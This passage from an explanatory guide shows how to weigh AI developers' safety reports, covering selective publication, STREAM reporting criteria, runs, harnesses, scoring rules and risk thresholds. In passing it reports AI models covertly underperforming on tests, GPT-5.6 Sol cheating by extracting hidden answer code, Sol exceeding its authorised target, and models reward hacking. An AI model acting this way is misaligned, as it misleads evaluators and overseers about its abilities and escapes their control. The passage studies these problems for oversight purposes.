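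Because of the missing trials, the journals overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files (in standard deviations, a common unit for comparing trials). The drugs still beat a placebo in the full record, which is mildly reassuring, but the sample contained only drugs that the FDA had approved, so it could not have included one that looked good in the journals and failed in the files. Turner and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so rejection by a journal cannot explain a result missing from one.

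A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results reported accurately, six were not published, and two were published only in a joint paper that presented them as a success. The share of unsuccessful trials reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs, on a slightly revised count, to 47% for the newer ones. The overstatement of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

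In the time between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. Four drugs are also a small sample, and the study looked at whether the drugs worked, not whether they were safe.

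Selective publication would also make AI developers' results less informative, although the antidepressant percentages don't apply to them because their tests and incentives are different. In the invented example, suppose the developer has ten tests as good as the good one, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a model that is over the threshold. It runs all ten and announces only a reassuring result. A model over the threshold would pass at least one test 65% of the time. The announcement is then weaker evidence than one based on the poor test, and it lowers the chance that the model is over the threshold only from 20% to about 14%. Real tests overlap, so running ten of them would weaken the evidence less than this. Still, readers can make some allowance for the selection only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

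### Admissions and track records

Developers benefit when people believe their models are safe, so they are fairly likely to offer a reassurance whether or not it is true. They have much less reason to announce a weakness that does not exist. An admission against the developer's interest therefore usually has a higher likelihood ratio than a reassurance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's safeguards have a 20% chance of containing a certain flaw. A developer with the flaw admits it 40% of the time, and a developer without it reports it anyway, by mistake or from excess caution, 2% of the time. An admission raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 83%. Silence lowers it only to about 13%, because most developers with the flaw also say nothing.

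OpenAI admits, for example, that it would probably fail to catch Astra covertly underperforming on tests. Readers should believe this admission and therefore put less trust in the card's low scores on dangerous abilities. How much less depends on how likely Astra was to underperform deliberately.

Some apparent admissions benefit the developer. A company that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good with software. If a developer without the flaw in the example would claim it 20% of the time for the publicity, the admission would raise the chance of a flaw to only 33%. Developers may also admit small faults to make their larger reassurances more believable. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming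 or fear being sued for staying quiet. These motives are respectable, but they make an admission of one fault only weak evidence that the developer has admitted the others.

A track record can help a reader estimate how often a developer gives false reassurance, as long as it includes cases in which the developer had bad news. Suppose a developer has declared ten models to be below a threshold and was right every time. If all ten were far too weak to be dangerous, a worthless test would have produced the same record. When the developer did have bad news, a reader can check whether it published the news and whether it did so before somebody else found out.

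Even a record of this kind is weak evidence unless it is long. If a developer had met ten dangerous models and correctly reported all ten, its true rate of false reassurance could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. No AI developer has released close to that many models over a severe threshold. OpenAI's correction of Astra's health scores counts slightly in its favor, and Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts slightly against Google, but both are weak evidence of how either company would handle a dangerous result.

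Records also go out of date. The drug companies in the 2022 study published unsuccessful trials more candidly than a reader of the 2008 study would have predicted. An AI developer's behaviour could improve or worsen as the rules tighten or a release becomes worth more money.

### Doubtful inputs and overlapping evidence

The arithmetic above is exact, but most of its inputs are guesses. Nobody has counted how often AI developers wrongly declare a model below a threshold, and two sensible people could start with very different opinions of the same model. This is partly why the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case avoided probabilities.

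Trying several guesses shows how the result changes. The table gives the chance that the model in the invented example is over the threshold after the developer announces that the model is below it.

| Chance beforehand | Good test | Unknown test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 38.7% |

A reader who began at 50% and learns that the test was good ends up at 9.5%, close to the 8.4% of a reader who began at 20% and knows nothing about the test. Describing the test can therefore make up for a large difference in initial opinion. The reader does not need to know which guess about the test is right if every plausible one leads to the same decision. But if the decision changes from one column to the next, the reader needs more information about the test, which calculation cannot supply.

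Overlapping evidence is a more serious problem, because it can make a reader very confident for no good reason. Suppose the developer runs a second good test and gets the same reassuring result. If the two tests fail independently, the reader can multiply by 9.5 twice, and the chance that the model is over the threshold falls to about 0.3%. But if the second test would fail whenever the first does, it adds nothing and the chance stays at 2.6%. Tests may well fail together if they share a harness or a method of elicitation, or if they measure nearly the same skill, as most of DeepMind's tests of situational awareness do.

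A reader should count a result as one piece of evidence, even if the developer reports it in a system card, repeats it in a blog post and has a spokesperson quote it to a newspaper.

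## Checking whether an evaluation's method is reported well enough

How a developer ran a test can matter as much to a reader as the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should contain for outsiders to judge a test of chemical or biological abilities. Most of it applies equally well to tests of hacking and other dangerous skills. An assessor can turn it into seven checks, which work best in the order below because an early gap can make later details useless, as when a report gives a precise score but doesn't explain what the test was meant to measure.

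### The seven checks

The assessor first looks for the threat the test represents: who the attacker is, what they want to make, and which of the model's abilities would help them. One of McCaslin and colleagues' examples is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Questions about laboratory troubleshooting suit that threat because such a group lacks practical skill, but they are much less relevant to an expert designing a new virus.

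The second thing to check is how the developer built and graded the test. The report should give the number of questions, their format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded open-ended answers, it should also state their qualifications and how often they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the developer should name it and compare some of its marks with an expert's, since AI graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

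Third, the assessor checks which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on. An early version may be less capable than the one the developer released.

The fourth item is elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra software, more time and the best of five answers. If the developer had decided that any score below 60% ruled out the danger, the choice of set-up alone would have determined whether it was ruled out.

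The fifth check is whether the report gives the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. The sixth is whether it describes the human baseline, which is how well people do on the same test. Readers need to know how many people took it, what they were expert in, and how much time, help and pay they got. Experts with little time or reason to try will score below their ability, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

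Finally, the assessor looks for what result would have changed the developer's decision, and for evidence that the developer chose it before seeing the score. If there were several tests, the report also needs to include the rule for combining their results, for example whether a high score on one test would have been enough to change the decision.

### How STREAM gives credit

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it includes all the minimum required information, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the items on a longer list. The table shows one criterion from each category.

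| Category | Criteria | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and the threat it bears on | Also why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limits |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key | Also how anyone checked it |
| Elicitation | 3 | A list of the methods used | Also the details, including limits on time or computing |
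| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty | Also the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | Also how the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Also whether the developer registered this in advance |

The information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence themselves. No single test can score all 28 points, since some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders.

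McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion that applies. That standard is too strict to be much use as a pass mark. The total score can also mislead, because a report loses one point whether it fails to say who graded the answers or fails to describe elicitation, although the second gap is usually far more damaging. An assessor learns more from seeing which criteria a report misses than from its total score.

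STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers the experimental design that many uplift studies use.

Uplift studies need the same checks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies, including a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants, reported no statistical method and found "no evidence of uplift". A trial that small could miss a large effect. If four of the eight had used AI and four had not, three successes with AI and none without it would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

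### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and all three then settled any differences. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the grades measure how much the reports disclosed, not whether anyone broke a rule.

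| Report | Criteria met at least partly | A strength | A gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Explained clearly how OpenAI had changed a public test of laboratory protocols | No confidence intervals on a virology test |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Gave thresholds for individual tests | No sample question from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
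| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Gave labelled confidence intervals | No scores from human experts |

Reed and colleagues checked three reports against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement Reed and colleagues want by copying one another. But none of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The last two omissions are serious because they leave readers unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to test it, or whether any score would have led to a different decision.

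The missing human scores made the Gemini report much harder to judge. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google rated the model below its alert threshold for these risks. That may have been right, because answering questions is a long way from making a weapon, but readers needed the human scores to weigh that judgement.

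Precise checking is difficult. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared eight developers' reports and said the same Gemini report included human and expert baselines, which Reed and colleagues could not find. The two groups may have read different versions or meant different things by a baseline. The institute's comparison also shows how much better the three companies' reporting was than that of some others. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with such weapons but described no method, and the institute found no description of biological or chemical tests from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

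Cards from late 2026 still vary in how fully they report these details. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the threshold and the number of items for the viral-shell test but barely explains the threshold, while Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon gives neither scores nor thresholds for its red-teaming.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed, to find out what it can do, or with them in place, to find out what an ordinary user could get from it. Researchers call the two kinds of results pre-mitigation and post-mitigation. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that readers need both.

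The evaluators compared four models that were already public. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they measured ability with weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
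|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers need both columns of results to compare these models. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the first column, and o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro in the second. But o1 depended much more on its safeguards than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, because someone who got around them, for example by jailbreaking o1, retraining it or stealing its weights, would have a more knowledgeable model.

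Bowen and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and they chose their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, arbitrarily. A model that complies may give a wrong answer, so the 50% for GPT-4o is not the share of requests on which it would have helped a weapon-maker. Neither limitation weakens the case for reporting both results.

Refusals can also make a single score misleading. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45%, but it was right on 75% of the questions it answered. A developer that reported only the 45% could mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to give the number of refusals wherever refusals affected the result.

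Removing the safeguards does not always reveal a model's full ability. On two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse may damage its skills. When a developer reports both scores, the higher one is the better guide to what the model can do.

Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported only one kind of result. Their survey covers older models, and OpenAI has since published both kinds of result for Astra.

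### What the number of runs reveals

Suppose a developer sets a model a dangerous task 20 times and it fails every time. If p is its true rate of success and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The model might therefore succeed up to 14% of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the same calculation gives about 1%. For 20 or more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation.

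The difference matters because an attacker can usually try again. If the true success rate is 14%, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 18% if the rate is 1%.

If a report says only that the model never completed the task, readers cannot calculate how high its true success rate might be. Zero successes in five runs would be consistent with a rate of up to 45%, and zero in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. A developer that ran the task 300 times loses most of the credit for its work if it does not publish the number of runs.

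The runs also have to be independent. A developer could reach 300 runs by setting 300 different tasks once each, or by setting 30 tasks ten times each. If the model always fails a given task for the same reason, the repeats add almost nothing, and the result is closer to 30 failures, in which case the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. Reports should therefore give both the number of tasks and how many times each was attempted.

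Repeated runs are still useful because models are often inconsistent. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to report that a model given the same task under identical conditions often succeeded on one run and failed on another. A single run can therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

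A reader can sometimes estimate part of a score's uncertainty from the number of test items. Astra scored 0.528 on the viral-shell test by ranking 1,100 variants. If OpenAI used the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, the 95% range from the choice of variants alone is roughly 0.48 to 0.57, which is below the threshold of 0.600. Luck in choosing the variants is therefore unlikely to explain why Astra fell short. The calculation does not cover how much the score would change on another attempt or with better elicitation.

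More runs cannot make up for poor elicitation. If the model lacks a tool it needs for the task, it may fail all 300 runs, and the calculated upper bound on its success rate will still be a reassuring 1%.

### Official guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to running benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary, preliminary guidance on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and encourages them to release transcripts and qualify their claims. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off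 between cost and uncertainty.

NIST's AI 800-3 uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that, in many cases, measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The most detailed official advice is for outside testers, and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and why, any attempts to get around them, and every set-up they tried and discarded. It also tells them to run each question several times, report the uncertainty, keep full logs of what the model did, and adjust their prompts on one set of questions but report results from another. Using the same questions for both usually makes a model look more capable than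 it is, which is a safer error when testing for dangerous abilities than when advertising the model.

The network's guidance doesn't cover agents, red-teaming, uplift studies or how to interpret results. It recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle their plans before testing the model. But a developer could follow all of the guidance without saying which score would have stopped a release, so an assessor still needs STREAM's questions about the decision.

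### What developers can publish safely

The main objection to full reporting is that it could help attackers or spoil the test for later models. That is a good reason to withhold most test questions, answer keys and methods of attack, but not the number of questions and runs, the model version, the graders' qualifications, the human scores or the threshold, because these details would give an attacker little help.

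A single sample question is usually also safe to publish if the developer removes the dangerous parts. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, black-out text hides the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps, but the remaining text still shows that the question requires a full experimental protocol rather than a textbook fact. Reed and colleagues accept that publishing a question carries some risk of contamination, but point out that the risk is far lower than for a whole test. The developer could also drop that question from later runs.

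Elicitation details are harder to divide into public and private parts, because readers need many of them to judge the elicitation, and the same details might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish what they can and show the rest to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice. This is a reasonable compromise, and STREAM gives full credit for it.

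The objection that reporting takes too much time is weaker. Safety teams often work under severe time pressure before a release, but a developer that has run a test properly already knows which model it tested and how many questions it used. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

### Well-described tests can still be poor

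STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use a STREAM score to decide whether a model is safe. DeepMind published its tests of situational awareness openly, for example, but outside reviewers still found them too narrow.

In its report on o3, OpenAI said it had given the model a virology test in which it had to pick the one correct answer to each question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a harder format that requires the model to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models, so the equal scores were not good evidence that o3 was no more capable than o1.

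## Comparing results between models and developers

Developers often explain a score by comparing it with one from an older model or a competitor. The comparison can be unfair even if both scores are accurate, because the testers may have run the two models under different conditions.

### What has to match

The two models must take the same version of the test, since testers add, drop and correct tasks. They also need the same harness (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts) and comparable elicitation, including how long each model could reason. Testers must score both models by the same rule, which must cover partly finished work and cheating. Safeguards should be on for both models or off for both. Finally, the tested version of each model should be the one the reader wants to know about.

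OpenAI left one of these conditions unclear when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It had tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did, but it didn't say in the comparison whether Astra's safeguards were on. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

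### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work.

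| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A reader shown only one of these figures would conclude either that Astra still had a long way to go on games that people can solve (62.7%) or that it had mastered them (99.9%). The harness mattered far more than the reasoning effort. Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness.

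Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. On the Standard harness, which was used for GPT-5.6 Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison came from changing the harness.

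The Standard harness score is better for ranking developers, because every model gets the same set-up. The higher score is better for judging how dangerous a model might be, since an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best.

### One set of attempts and three time horizons

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating, where the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

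METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so a reader shown only that figure would see nothing new. A reader shown only the 270-hour figure would think Sol could do nearly seven weeks of work by itself. The 71-hour figure falls between them, but its interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion because METR had lost all its data for several of the most informative long tasks.

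The 11.3-hour figure is the right one to compare with other models' results, because METR counted their cheating as failure too. But it can misstate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, and cheating that goes undetected counts as success. For some risks, the cheating is itself evidence of a dangerous skill. For example, a model that extracts hidden source code fails the programming task but shows fairly well that it can hack.

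METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. An assessor deciding whether to accept that conclusion should weigh this evidence rather than the 11.3-hour figure.

### Full completion and partial credit

On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, a full-completion score counts only finished tasks, while a partial-credit score also counts some of the steps. Suppose there are 100 tasks of five equal steps each. Model A completes four steps of every task but finishes none, while Model B finishes 40 tasks and completes no steps of the other 60.

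Suppose Model A scores 80% with partial credit and 0% when only full completion counts, while Model B scores 40% either way. A would look twice as good as B under the first rule and useless under the second. If A's developer reported partial credit and B's reported full completion, readers would see 80% and 40% and couldn't tell from the scores that the rules differed. OpenAI advertises Astra as the world's best computer-use model, and readers can check that claim only against competitors' scores under the same rule.

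Full completion matters most to a customer who wants to hand over a job without supervising it. For dangerous tasks, partial credit can be more informative, because an attacker may be able to do the last step without help.

A comparison can still be useful when two models were tested under different conditions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work scored with partial credit. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Even with full marks on those nine, Fable would have caught up only if it had scored below about 25% on the other 113. OpenAI also ran Astra at "xhigh" effort and Fable at its maximum. More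 effort usually helps, so this probably favoured Fable, though the two companies' effort settings may not be equivalent.

### Why "High" at one company is not a level at another

Two developers may run the same test but use the result to decide different things. The table summarises the thresholds in the three companies' policies at the end of 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

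| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | **High:** helps novices create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without human help | **CBRN-3:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons. **CBRN-4:** substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | **CBRN uplift level 1:** helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
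| Cyber | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on them | No formal threshold | **Cyber uplift level 1:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Research automation | **High:** like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automated AI research | **AI R&D-4:** does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. **AI R&D-5:** dramatically accelerates progress | **Acceleration level 1:** has substantially accelerated AI progress. **Automation level 1:** does all the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

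OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3 both concern people with basic training, but OpenAI's category covers only biological and chemical threats, while Anthropic's also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind adds a condition about the scale of the harm. A model that helped a novice make a known poison might therefore be High at OpenAI but below Google DeepMind's threshold if the poison was unlikely to kill many people.

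The higher levels differ more. CBRN-4 covers a model that helps a state programme that already has expert teams, while OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps a single expert or works without people, so a model could reach either level without reaching the other.

The same risk label can also mean different things at different developers. Microsoft and OpenAI both use "High" and "Critical", and METR quotes their definitions together. A model that significantly lowered the barriers for unskilled people to make a known weapon would be Critical at Microsoft but could be only High at OpenAI.

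OpenAI's High rating for research automation describes how useful the model is as an assistant, while Anthropic's AI R&D-5 describes how fast the whole field or company is moving. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement the same month. A reader can't tell from these statements which company's models do more of the research.

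People can disagree about what a level requires even under a single company's policy. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI's policy therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

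The definitions can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate set of risk tiers. An assessor should therefore record each definition with its date and compare the definitions instead of the labels.

### What the indices measure

Several organisations grade the developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

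Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The graders chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the graders agreed on a C or whether it is the average of an A and an F. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

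Some indicators have little to do with whether a model is safe. One credits companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another credits them for endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence. An overall grade can also hide a serious complaint. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the panel criticised Anthropic, the top-graded company, for "questionable military engagements". For an assessor interested in dangerous abilities, the risk-assessment grades, where OpenAI came slightly ahead of Anthropic, are more relevant than the overall grade.

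The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures only what companies disclose about their main models. It covers 15 topics, including training data, computing power and what happens after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

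The fall may not mean that companies became more secretive, because in 2025 the researchers added indicators and graded some companies, including xAI, for the first time. To find out, a reader would need scores for the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

### Does grading disclosure reward good writing?

A company could raise its transparency score by hiring better writers, without making any model safer. The Safety Index partly has the same problem, because it relies mostly on documents the companies publish. The institute admits it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

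Companies shouldn't get credit for work that outsiders have no evidence of, since that would reward them for hinting at secret precautions. But withholding credit is different from concluding that the precautions don't exist. A missing safety framework should count against a company much more than missing details about how it protects its model weights, which it has a good reason to keep secret.

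The safety company Gray Swan's tests of model behavior provide a rough check on the Safety Index grades. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the highest grades, took the top seven places. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from xAI, which failed the index. Google's Gemini 4 models did best on a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read.

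These few results are inconclusive, especially because the index used evidence from before June and some of the models came out later. They suggest that a company's grade is some guide to how its models behave, but a poor substitute for testing the model itself.

### What common standards would fix

If every developer ran the same tasks with the same harness and scoring rule, most of the mismatches above would disappear. A third party could also rerun the tests to check whether a developer had reported its results accurately. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a small version of this, in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

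Choosing the shared measure is difficult. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use it in shared safety standards. Models process text in pieces called tokens. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is:

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

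Lower is better. OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.80 for models with strong mathematical and cybersecurity skills.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs divide text into tokens differently. This can change scores a great deal. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is 80 for both. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, they score 0.80 and 1.00, about the same gap as between OpenAI's strong models and GPT-3.5.

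Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem but not the others. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that third parties cannot verify the results. The measure also does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It might work as one shared indicator if an outside body held the test text, but it could not replace tests of dangerous abilities.

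### What they would cost

A common harness treats every model the same, but it can hold some models back. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Astra's results suggest the complaint had merit. ARC Prize now accepts both set-ups and labels each result on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* by harness, which seems the best solution.

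Re-testing is also expensive. ARC Prize lists costs for Astra at six levels of effort under each of two harnesses, and the twelve runs total about $358,500 for one model on one benchmark. Tests of dangerous abilities may also need expert graders, and the developer has to give the testers access.

Standard tests also tend to favour tasks that a computer can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes models look better than they are at messier real work. METR's results in November 2026 give him some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

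Any fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure better models reliably. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 were all between 96.7% and 99.9%, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model. METR's 270-hour figure for Sol was far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

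Replacing a test makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Testers can reduce the problem by running several models on both the old and new tests to see how the scores relate, but they have to do this before the old test becomes too easy.

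## Judging what has been withheld

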